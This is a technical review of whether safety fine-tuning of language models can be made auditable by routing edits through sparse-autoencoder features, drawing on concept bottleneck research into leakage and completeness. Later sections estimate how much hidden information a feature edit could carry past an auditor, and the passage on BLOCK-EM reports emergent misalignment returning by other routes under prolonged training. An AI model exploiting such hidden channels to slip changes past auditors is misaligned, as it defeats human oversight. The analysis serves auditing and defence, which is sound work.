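# Safety fine-tuning through interpretable features: can the edits be audited?

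## Fine-tuning, feature dictionaries and concept bottlenecks

Safety fine-tuning is extra training to make a language model refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Developers can test the new weights, but nobody can read them, because no line in the file corresponds to "refuse requests for explosives". Since 2023, a small line of research has tried to make the changes readable by having training act through *features*, which are directions inside the model with short text labels such as "legal terms and court case references". If training could only turn features up or down, an auditor could list the changes and perhaps undo individual ones.

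The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list. An older kind of classifier, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), takes a similar approach. It first predicts named concepts and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. Researchers have spent some years studying how CBMs fail, so that work is a useful guide to where feature-level edits of language models may fail.

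### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the plainer kind. The developer collects prompts with model answers (a request for a bomb recipe, say, followed by a refusal) and adjusts the weights so that each token of the answer, a word or piece of a word, becomes more probable given what precedes it. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, training moves the weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ so as to maximise

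Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over every token of every answer.

Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to such judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it. Newer recipes skip the reward model. SimPO, the one that Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, use, minimises

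−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻|x) − γ ).

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, |y| a response's length in tokens, β a scale, γ a target margin and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely per token than the rejected one, by more than the margin. The formula doesn't include the judge's reason for the preference, so if preferred responses also tend to have tidier formatting, making tidy formatting more likely will lower the loss too.

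Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes the model and adds a small trainable *adapter* to some of its weight matrices. A frozen d × k matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k and the rank r is small. Training starts with A random and B at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, and the model runs as fast as before. In GPT-3, a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 update to it has 98,304 trainable numbers.

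This saves a lot of memory but makes the update barely easier to interpret. The individual numbers in B and A have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible r × r matrix R, BR and R⁻¹A give exactly the same update. The update's effect also depends on the input x, because it adds BAx to the layer's output and later layers transform that addition nonlinearly. Ferrao and colleagues also point out that the new behaviour and the model's old abilities share the same parameters. When a model turns out to be sycophantic after preference training, it is hard to tell which part of the change caused it.

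Looking at single neurons is of limited help because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond in several unrelated contexts. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. The overlap does little damage as long as few features are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those directions.

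### Rewriting an activation as features

An SAE takes an activation x, the list of d numbers that a model holds at one layer while it processes one token, and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned offsets; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature (also called a latent) on this token. The matching column of D is the feature's *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. An SAE's *dictionary* is the set of features it has learned at one layer. The *reconstruction error*, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that these features do not reproduce.

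Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁. The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second is the sum of the strengths and pushes most of them to zero, so a larger α gives shorter descriptions but worse copies. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer form that zeroes every strength below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's release for its Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features.

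In a toy example, the activation has two coordinates, x = (4, 1), and the dictionary has three features, labeled "medicine", "numbered lists" and "dangerous request". Their decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and adds offsets of −1, −1 and −2.2, which gives f = (3, 0, 1). With no decoder offset, the reconstruction is 3d₁ + 1d₃ = (3.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction error is (0.4, 0.2).

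If we now raise "dangerous request" from 1 to 3, the decoder returns 3d₁ + 3d₃ = (4.8, 2.4). Adding the error back gives (5.2, 2.6), which is the original activation plus 2d₃. *Steering* means adding or removing a direction in this way while the model runs, without changing its weights. *Ablation* means setting a feature, or an edit to it, to zero to see what depends on it.

Running the edited activation, (5.2, 2.6), back through the encoder gives strengths of 4.2, 1.6 and 3, so editing one feature has changed all three readings, including one that was inactive. Worse, d₃ equals 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so raising "medicine" by 1.2 and "numbered lists" by 1.6 would have produced the same activation. An auditor given that second list of edits would see nothing about danger. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions overlap far less than these. But a dictionary with more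 directions than dimensions always allows some alternative list, and only the preference for short lists selects one.

Researchers label the features after training, usually by machine. Each label is a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and some are poor. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict the feature's strength on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Among the labels for the first five features in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

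A feature's label is a hypothesis about when the feature fires. What the feature does to the output has to be tested separately, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a feature that fires on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that without suitable constraints features can duplicate or absorb one another. A label may then cover only some of the cases that its wording suggests.

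### The concept bottleneck

A doctor who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for particular signs, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a neural network that uses the same approach. A concept predictor g turns the image x into scores for ten such signs, and a label predictor h turns the scores into a severity grade. The grade depends on the image only through the scores, so a doctor who notices that the network has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can overwrite that score and see how the grade changes. Setting a concept to a chosen value by hand and observing the output is called an *intervention*.

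There are three ways to train the two halves. In independent training, g learns to predict the signs from images while h learns to predict the grade from the signs that human experts recorded; the two meet only at test time, when h must suddenly work with g's imperfect scores. Sequential training fits g first and then trains h on g's own scores, which removes the mismatch. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

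(error on the grade) + λ × (error on the signs).

As λ shrinks towards zero this becomes an ordinary network with no interest in the signs, and as λ grows it approaches sequential training.

On the knee images, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error in the grade was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with joint or sequential training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues trained models to distinguish 200 bird species, the error rate was 17.5% for the ordinary network, 19.9% with joint training, and about 24% with independent or sequential training. Joint training closed most of the gap because it could adjust the concepts to suit the task.

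That adjustment can cause *leakage*, where a concept's score carries information beyond what its label describes. A score of 0.83 for "bone spur", for example, can encode something besides the presence of a bone spur, and joint training encourages g to include that extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage as a hazard of end-to-end training with graded scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning, and that sequential training reduces leakage because g is not trained on the final answer. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), training g and h separately and passing h only a yes or no for each concept prevents leakage by construction.

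*Completeness* is the degree to which the named concepts cover what the task requires; a CBM with no concept for joint space would be incomplete for grading knees. A *side channel* is a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that if h receives the X-ray as well as the scores, nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation, because the image still supplies h with the information the doctor overruled.

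A CBM is trained to match concepts that people chose beforehand, whereas an SAE learns directions that are labelled afterwards. This difference weakens the analogy between them and puts SAEs at a disadvantage. Koh and colleagues judge whether interventions will be meaningful by comparing predicted concepts with their true values. SAE features have no true values to compare against, and the nearest substitute is the label's score.

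### Four ways to put features in the path

The idea of training through features is almost as old as the use of SAEs on language models. In 2023, a student project at MIT proposed using SAEs to make RLHF more interpretable. A later prototype of "interpretable fine-tuning" trained one multiplier per feature inside the SAE and plotted each multiplier over the course of training. Most of the tens of thousands of plots were flat, since a multiplier gets a training signal only on tokens where its feature is active. The developer hoped the plots would expose harmful biases or poisoned examples in a dataset. Later work has used four designs for such *feature-level edits*, which differ considerably in what they leave free to change.

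The strictest design replaces the original activation with Df′ + c, where f′ holds the edited strengths, and so drops the reconstruction error. If the SAE sits on the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer, later layers receive only what the dictionary can express, much as in a CBM. Performance drops sharply. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a measurement on GPT-4 in which replacing activations with SAE reconstructions made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The strengths can also still leak information, because they are graded numbers. And if later layers are trained too, the list of edits does not cover what they learn.

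A gentler design keeps x and adds a decoded change:

x′ = x + Dv(x).

The vector v(x) sets how far to turn each feature up or down on this token, and the reconstruction error passes through unchanged, so the model keeps whatever the dictionary missed. FSRL, the adapter that Ferrao and colleagues train on Gemma 2, has this form. By construction, v lists every change the adapter makes, and setting v to zero returns the original model exactly. But the features do not constrain when the adapter acts, because it computes v from the whole of x, including the part that the features do not describe. The list therefore records which features changed but not what caused the changes. The decoder also imposes little restriction, because its columns normally span the whole activation space and Dv can equal any change. The restriction comes mainly from the penalty that keeps v short. A smaller complication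 is that the implementation does not let a feature's strength drop below zero. In the toy case, an instruction to lower "dangerous request" by 2 would lower it by only 1.

LoRA can build the restriction into the weights. The update's output BAx is always a combination of the columns of B, so if those columns lie in the span of chosen decoder directions, the output does too. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, pick the features whose strengths differ most between safe and unsafe responses, condense their decoder directions into a few perpendicular vectors, and initialize B with those. Training can then move B anywhere, and the optional penalty they add acts on the model's activations, not on B itself. The perpendicular vectors also blend several decoder directions, so a column of B no longer has one label. And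 A, which determines what inputs trigger the update, is unrestricted even if B doesn't change.

One can also apply the restriction after fine-tuning, by projecting the finished weight change onto decoder directions. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* and objected to the whole approach, arguing that decoder directions describe how a model represents information, while a weight change describes how its computation differs, and that the two are different geometric objects. The objection seems strongest for matrices whose outputs are in a different space from the activations the SAE reads. When a matrix writes directly into those activations, its output side and the decoder directions share a space, so it makes sense to compare them.

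The last design leaves fine-tuning alone except for a penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use it against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. They choose a small set of features that steering tests tie to the behaviour. For a feature that rises with misalignment, they add to the training loss

λ × ReLU(strength in the tuned model − strength in the original model)²,

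averaged over the tokens of the training answers. A rise costs something and a fall costs nothing; for features that drop with misalignment the sign is reversed. Because the penalty reads the activation itself, it would catch the toy edit under either of its two descriptions, since both push "dangerous request" from 1 to 3. It would miss a shift of (1.6, −1.2), which is just as long and leaves that reading at exactly 1. All other features, the reconstruction error and the other layers are free to change, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu do find that misalignment can return under prolonged training, apparently by other routes.

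Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, give a general reason to expect such detours. Write h₀ for the original input to a layer and W₀ for its original weights. To first order, the change in the layer's output is proportional to

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀.

The paper concludes that a defence must constrain both weights and activations. If only the weights are fixed, a shifted input Δh still passes through them. If only the activations on some reference prompts are fixed, ΔW can still act on other prompts. The point about activations looks sound, but the point about weights needs a qualification. The same prompt can produce a shifted input only if some earlier weight has changed, so a constraint on the weights of every layer would be harder to evade than the formula suggests. The paper's own method constrains both, but it derives the permitted weight changes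 from the model's activations on harmful prompts, not from decoder directions, so that part of the defence may protect the model without giving an auditor any information.

### What "auditable" demands

An edit should count as auditable only if someone can at least list which features changed, in which direction, by how much and on what inputs. Having names for the features is not enough. Even listing the changes is difficult. The developer of the early prototype could not find a good way to rank them for a human reader, because features fire at very different rates and strengths, and a large change to a rare feature may matter less than a slight change to one that is nearly always on.

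The list must also let an auditor who hasn't seen the model's outputs predict roughly how its behaviour will differ, and be right more often than someone without the list. Labels that describe only when a feature fires are weak evidence of how behaviour will change. The two descriptions of the toy edit, for example, would lead two auditors to different predictions about the same model.

The list should also allow correction, so that removing a wrong item removes the matching behaviour and leaves the rest roughly as it was. CBM interventions are the model for this, but Koh and colleagues state that there is no reason to expect an intervention to give a meaningful result when the predicted concepts do not align with the true ones.

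Finally, the list must include every important change. This is the completeness requirement again, applied to the change instead of the task, and the four designs differ most on it. With an added term Dv(x), the list covers all the changes the adapter makes, though it doesn't explain why the adapter makes them. If a LoRA update is only initialized from decoder directions, the list shows where training began. A penalty on chosen features produces a list of features that were supposed to stay unchanged, but no list of changes, so an auditor needs other means to find out what the model learned instead.

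## How concept scores carry information their labels do not name

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) revealed leakage by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. It used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, but each model could pass only one of the ten signs to its label predictor. Each model was compared with an oracle, a predictor that received only the true value of that sign. If a score described only its sign, the model should do about as well as the oracle. The jointly trained models did far better, with a typical error in the grade of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the sign, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. A joint model with all ten signs had an error of 0.42, so training had put nearly as much information about the grade into one sign's score as into all ten.

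Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the problem to joint training. They judged the sequential and independent models to be about level with the oracle, and suggested that only independent training might deliver the benefits claimed for CBMs. But the problem may extend beyond joint training, because the sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten signs, by 0.02 to 0.09, even though their concept predictors were trained without grades.

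In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor to say whether each remaining digit was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer was always no. They then froze the predictor and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the predictor's two probabilities. If those probabilities had carried only the information in their labels, the second network would have been right about half the time. It was right 69% of the time, which shows that the probabilities also carried information about parity.

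The scores carried this extra information because they were *soft* (graded) instead of *hard* (a plain yes or no). A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". One digit might get a probability of 0.02 and another 0.0001, and although both round to "no", the difference gives the second network information about the image. The "four" score largely tracked the main axis along which the images varied, and position on that axis alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The predictor leaked this information without being trained to. Making the scores uncorrelated with one another didn't stop the leak, because uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

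Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes most of the extra information they carry. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft scores gave high accuracy on two datasets whose concepts were designed to be uninformative about the label, and hard (rounded) scores reduced accuracy to about 0.5. But Mahinpei and colleagues tried hard concepts that had no meaning, each recording which side of a random plane an image fell on, and even a modest number of these captured more about the images than one might expect. The information is in the combination of scores rather than in any single one, much as twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object among a million.

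### Two concepts and an OR

Parisini and colleagues show leakage in a very small example with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is yes if at least one concept is yes. The table lists the four possible combinations of the concepts, with two sets of made-up scores for concept 1.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Faithful score for concept 1 | Leaky score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
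| no | no | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 0.5 as the dividing line, both scores are right about concept 1 in every row. But the leaky score also reveals the label, which is yes whenever the score is above 0.2, so a label predictor could ignore concept 2. Suppose it does, and a user sees the doubtful 0.35 in the second row and changes it to a firm no. The change is correct for concept 1, but it flips the prediction from yes to no, even though concept 2 is present and the label should still be yes.

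Parisini and colleagues trained three versions of this model and plotted the scores for concept 1. The hard model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, except for a small group near 0.5 where the model was unsure. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, where λ is the weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the scores split further by the label and the value of concept 2. Its concept accuracy was still almost the same as the hard model's. With λ = 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the label than the concept. As the user replaced scores with true values, the hard model's accuracy rose steadily, while the leakier models did worse.

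The leaky score in the table carries two kinds of extra information that Parisini and colleagues distinguish. *Concepts-task leakage* is information about the task label that the true concept does not contain. *Interconcept leakage* is information about the other concepts beyond what the true concept reveals.

### Measuring the excess

Both measures rest on mutual information, I(a, b), the average number of bits by which learning a reduces one's uncertainty about b. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H(b), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's score and y for the label. The concepts-task leakage score is

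CTLᵢ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y) ),

and the interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) ).

The formula subtracts the second term because a good concept should be informative about the label, so only the score's information beyond that counts as leakage. If the score is less informative than the true concept, the model has learned the concept badly, and the formula returns zero.

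Take a balanced yes-or-no label, so that H(y) = 1 bit, and a true concept that agrees with it 80% of the time. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, the concept carries

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.28 bits

about the label. Now suppose the learned score lets one guess the label correctly 95% of the time. The same sum with 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.71 bits. The leakage score is the difference, 0.44 before the two figures are rounded. A hard score could not do this without misreporting the concept: if it matched the label in 95% of cases, it could match the concept in at most 85%. A soft score can use its side of 0.5 for the concept and its exact position for the label, so concept accuracy can stay perfect while 0.44 bits leak.

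The OR example allows more leakage. If the two concepts are independent fair coin flips, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true value of concept 1 provides 0.31 bits of information about it. The leaky score provides all 0.81 bits, which gives a leakage score of 0.62. The leaky score also carries half a bit of information about concept 2, while the true value of concept 1 carries none.

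To test whether the leakage scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared them with a model's loss of accuracy under full intervention, which replaces every predicted concept with its true value. They calculated the loss by subtracting the model's accuracy after this replacement from the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. In one matched pair of models, concept accuracy was 99.3% and 99.5%, and label accuracy was 99.0% and 99.1%. Under full intervention, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 30 percentage points. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, which the usual accuracy tests could not do.

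Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84, on synthetic shapes, and was statistically significant on all eight. Interconcept leakage correlated somewhat less with the loss, between 0.41 and 0.86, and the correlation was significant on five of the eight. These correlations are useful but imperfect. The models in each comparison differed mainly in λ and in how they encoded their scores, so the results show that leakage and fragility rise together as supervision weakens, but are less informative about models trained in the same way.

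### What makes a model leak

A small λ is the most obvious cause of leakage, because training then rewards predicting the label more than keeping other information out of the concept scores. Raising λ reduces leakage only up to a point. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, leakage levelled off above zero, and at very high values of λ the label predictor sometimes failed to learn or leakage rose again.

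The encoding determines how far leakage can be reduced. Logits, which are scores that can take any value, leaked more than probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and extra supervision reduced leakage less for logits. Concept embedding models represent each concept with vectors instead of a single number. In these models, more supervision made the vectors more informative about other concepts as well as their own.

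A label predictor that is too simple also tends to increase leakage. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear predictor cannot express, the concept predictor can compute the combination itself and encode the result in the scores. An overly simple label predictor raised leakage in seven of nine comparisons. Removing some of the concepts that the label depends on raised it in 14 of 15. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends this second kind of leakage.

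Parisini and colleagues also found a subtler effect they call alignment leakage. Trainers of concept embedding models often replace some predicted concepts with their true values during training, to prepare the model for corrections. On two of five datasets, the model had learned to put more information about the label into the vector that a correct intervention would select. Correcting a concept then improves accuracy partly because it selects the vector with more leaked information. So a model that responds well to interventions may still leak, and training it to respond well can make that response a less reliable test for leakage.

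### A requirement without a limit

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this extra information to the training objective. A concept bottleneck model's loss requires that each concept be recoverable from its score, but it allows the score to encode other information too. A score could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be recovered from it. In statistical terms, training makes the score *sufficient* for its concept but not *minimal*.

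A Minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that score j carries about the input once the concept's true value is known. This quantity can't be computed directly, so the method penalises the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The method also adds noise to the scores. This pulls the scores of all images that contain the concept towards the same number, which leaves little room for the scores to carry other information about those images.

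To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues left some factors relevant to the label out of the concept list. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those factors beyond what the true concepts provide. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM at the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Hidden information, CBM | Hidden information, Minimal CBM | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, Minimal CBM |
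|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the remedy removed all the hidden information, and accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this is not a defect, because the concepts in those tasks carry little information about the label and the original accuracy had come from hidden information. That seems right, and it also means that the named concepts had only appeared to account for the perfect accuracy. The remedy did much less on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty removed about a twentieth of the hidden information and lowered accuracy by three points.

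The ordinary CBMs also retained information that did not help predict the label. On Shapes3D, their scores removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which has no bearing on its shape. The Minimal CBMs' scores removed none of this uncertainty. The incentive to encode extra information that helps predict the label therefore cannot fully explain the leakage. As the example of the missing fours and fives also showed, extra information stays in the scores unless something in the training removes it.

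### Disagreement about the measures

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage slightly differently, as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Makonnen and colleagues measure the information that all the scores together carry about the label once all the true concepts are known. In the OR example this is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the label, yet the leaky score still made a correct intervention fail. Their measure detects information from outside the concept list, while the scores of Parisini and colleagues also detect information that has moved from one concept to another. An auditor who wants to rely on individual concept labels needs to detect both.

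The formula is also hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then subtract one average loss from the other. Flaws in either classifier therefore affect the estimate. Some of their estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value. Random forests produced negative estimates often, small neural networks occasionally and boosted decision trees (XGBoost) rarely. The method also needs well-calibrated probabilities, and the estimates became steadier with more data. If the second classifier is too weak to decode what the scores contain, the estimate will be low even if leakage is high.

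Almost all the evidence for the estimator comes from synthetic data. In the main experiments, Makonnen and colleagues also generated the "predicted" concepts from a formula so that they could control how much information leaked. Only a preliminary test used scores from a trained CBM, again on synthetic data, and the estimate fell as λ rose, as it should.

A third measure, the oracle impurity score, trains small networks to predict one true concept from another concept's score. Parisini and colleagues found that it was well above zero even for hard models, which by construction do not leak, and that it varied too much from run to run to separate many pairs of models. Almudévar and colleagues found that it ranked models in nearly the same order as their measure of hidden information, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. These findings are compatible because a measure that scores above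 zero for models without leakage can still put models in roughly the right order. But it would be a poor basis for declaring any one model free of leakage.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *CBM-Bench*, testing six kinds of supervised CBM on three image datasets and measuring leakage with the concepts-task score. Hard models showed almost no leakage, and soft models showed more on every dataset. On birds, hard models lost little or no accuracy. On PartImageNet, which has 40 body-part concepts for 158 classes, their accuracy was only 9 to 10%, against 71 to 75% for the soft models and 77% for a network with no bottleneck.

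A predictor given the true PartImageNet concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models were far more accurate, so most of their accuracy must have come from information in the fine gradations of their concept scores. Measuring concept accuracy would not have exposed this, because theirs was 98% or more, which is usually taken to mean that a model identifies the parts correctly and classifies the object from them.

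One of the six was the Minimal CBM, which reached 72% on PartImageNet at the settings Alshami and colleagues chose. That is far above what the true concepts permit, so the model was still leaking heavily. Its concept accuracy on birds was also 72%, whereas Almudévar and colleagues had reported about 96%. The method may work well with careful tuning, but it is evidently easy to tune badly.

### What this predicts for feature-level edits

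*CBM-Bench* also covers classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it gives no leakage score for them because the formula compares a score with the true value of its concept, and an SAE feature has no true value. Alshami and colleagues found that the decoder directions in these dictionaries were well separated, but they warn that this geometric property does not guarantee that the features are meaningful. Leakage in SAE features therefore has to be studied by asking how much information they could carry.

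In an edit of the form x′ = x + Dv, the decoder directions can normally add up to any change. The restriction therefore has to come from sparsity, which pushes v, the list of feature changes, to change only a few features at a time. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304-dimensional activations, and a dictionary for it might contain 65,536 features. Without sparsity, a 63,232-dimensional family of lists v would produce any given change.

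Even a sparse edit can carry a lot of information. Suppose an edit may change 95 features on each token, about as many as one SAE-based model in *CBM-Bench* had active on a typical bird photograph. Sparsity does restrict this edit, because a combination of 95 directions cannot exactly reach most points in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But there are about 2^1,028 ways to choose 95 features from 65,536, so the choice of features alone can convey about 1,000 bits per token. By comparison, a decision to refuse or comply takes one bit, and picking the next token from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes about 18.

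The strengths of the changes can carry information in addition to the choice of which features change. Recording only whether each feature goes up or down adds 95 bits, while recording 16 levels of strength adds 380. Even with only five features per token, the choice of features still allows 73 bits. Rounding every strength to a fixed size would not stop edits from carrying hidden information, because most of the capacity is in which features change. The nearest precedent is the random planes of Mahinpei and colleagues, where many hard concepts, each of them accurate, together carried information that was not in any of their definitions.

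These figures measure capacity, the amount of information an edit could carry, rather than leakage. An adapter that turned the same 95 features up by the same amounts on every token would convey nothing about the prompt, though the calculation would still give 1,028 bits. Real edits probably reuse a limited set of features, and many features overlap so much that swapping one for another would barely affect the output. An edit may also carry only the information its labels describe. If a prompt concerns medicine, contains a list and asks for something dangerous, an edit that responds to those three facts uses some of the capacity without leaking anything. Leakage is only the information beyond what the labels describe. Measuring it requires some stand-in for a feature's true value, which is a problem for the tests of auditability.

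The capacity figure shows that the format does not prevent leakage, and the CBM experiments suggest that scores tend to carry extra information when nothing prevents it. The adapter's training objective makes this more likely. A CBM's objective includes a term, weighted by λ, that ties each score to its concept. An adapter trained only on preferences, with a penalty for long edits, has no such term, and in that respect it resembles a CBM with λ set to zero. Its reward depends on the model's responses, not the labels.

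An adapter differs from a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) in that the layers after it are frozen. In a CBM, the concept predictor and the label predictor can learn together to pass information that the concept labels don't describe, while an adapter can use only the responses that the later layers already have. This should limit leakage, but it is hard to say by how much, because those layers respond to the activation vector and not to the labels. Suppose an adapter raises "numbered lists" by 2.1 on ordinary requests and by 1.6 on dangerous ones. An auditor would see a formatting change in both cases. If the later layers turn the difference of 0.5 into a refusal, the edit has changed the model's safety behaviour through a feature whose label is accurate but unrelated to safety.

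The most likely failure is an edit whose features are all labeled accurately but whose effect depends on their exact strengths or on particular combinations. Coarser strengths and shorter feature lists should reduce the problem but not remove it. Larger dictionaries may make it worse even if each feature is easier to name, as adding random concepts did in work by Mahinpei and colleagues.

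## What happens when the concept set is incomplete

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage nearly always rose when they removed concepts that the label depended on. Training still rewards correct answers, so information that the named concepts can't supply tends to reach the output by another route. A dictionary of SAE features can have the same kind of gap, which matters most when a safety edit needs the missing concept.

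Write X for the input, C for the true values of all the named concepts and Y for the label. The concept set is complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

which means that someone who already knows the concepts learns almost nothing more about the label by looking at the input. In the OR example the quantity is zero, but if we dropped concept 2 from the list it would be half a bit.

The notion comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, who wanted to know whether a set of concepts found inside a trained network was enough to explain its predictions. Their test resembles replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction. It computes the concept scores at a middle layer, trains a small network to rebuild the activation from those scores alone, and passes the result to the original upper layers. The completeness score is

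(accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

Leaving one concept out of the set can reduce completeness from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that is the XOR of several coin flips, so it is "yes" when the number of heads is odd. The score is 1 when the set includes every flip but 0 when one is missing, because the missing flip can always reverse the answer. In a case like this, an auditor who understood 99 of the 100 relevant features would do no better than guessing.

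Another problem is that leaked information counts towards completeness when the scores are graded. On PartImageNet, where the soft models in *CBM-Bench* leaked heavily, the true concepts have a completeness of only about 0.15, but the same list of body parts has a completeness of 0.92 to 0.97 when calculated from the soft models' accuracy. SAE strengths are graded too, so a dictionary could score well on this test even if its labels left out most of what matters.

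Researchers rarely know how complete a real concept set is. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and pointed out that the usual datasets were not designed for concept supervision, so it is unclear whether their concepts cover the task. They address this by generating pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on body parts by a rule the researcher chooses. Nobody has such a rule to compare against for a language model's decision to refuse a request.

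### Lower accuracy, leakage or a side channel

A developer with an incomplete concept set can accept the lower accuracy that results when the label predictor receives only the concepts. Graded concept scores can recover some of the lost accuracy through leakage. The remaining option is to add a side channel, usually a block of unnamed units that feeds the same label predictor alongside the concepts.

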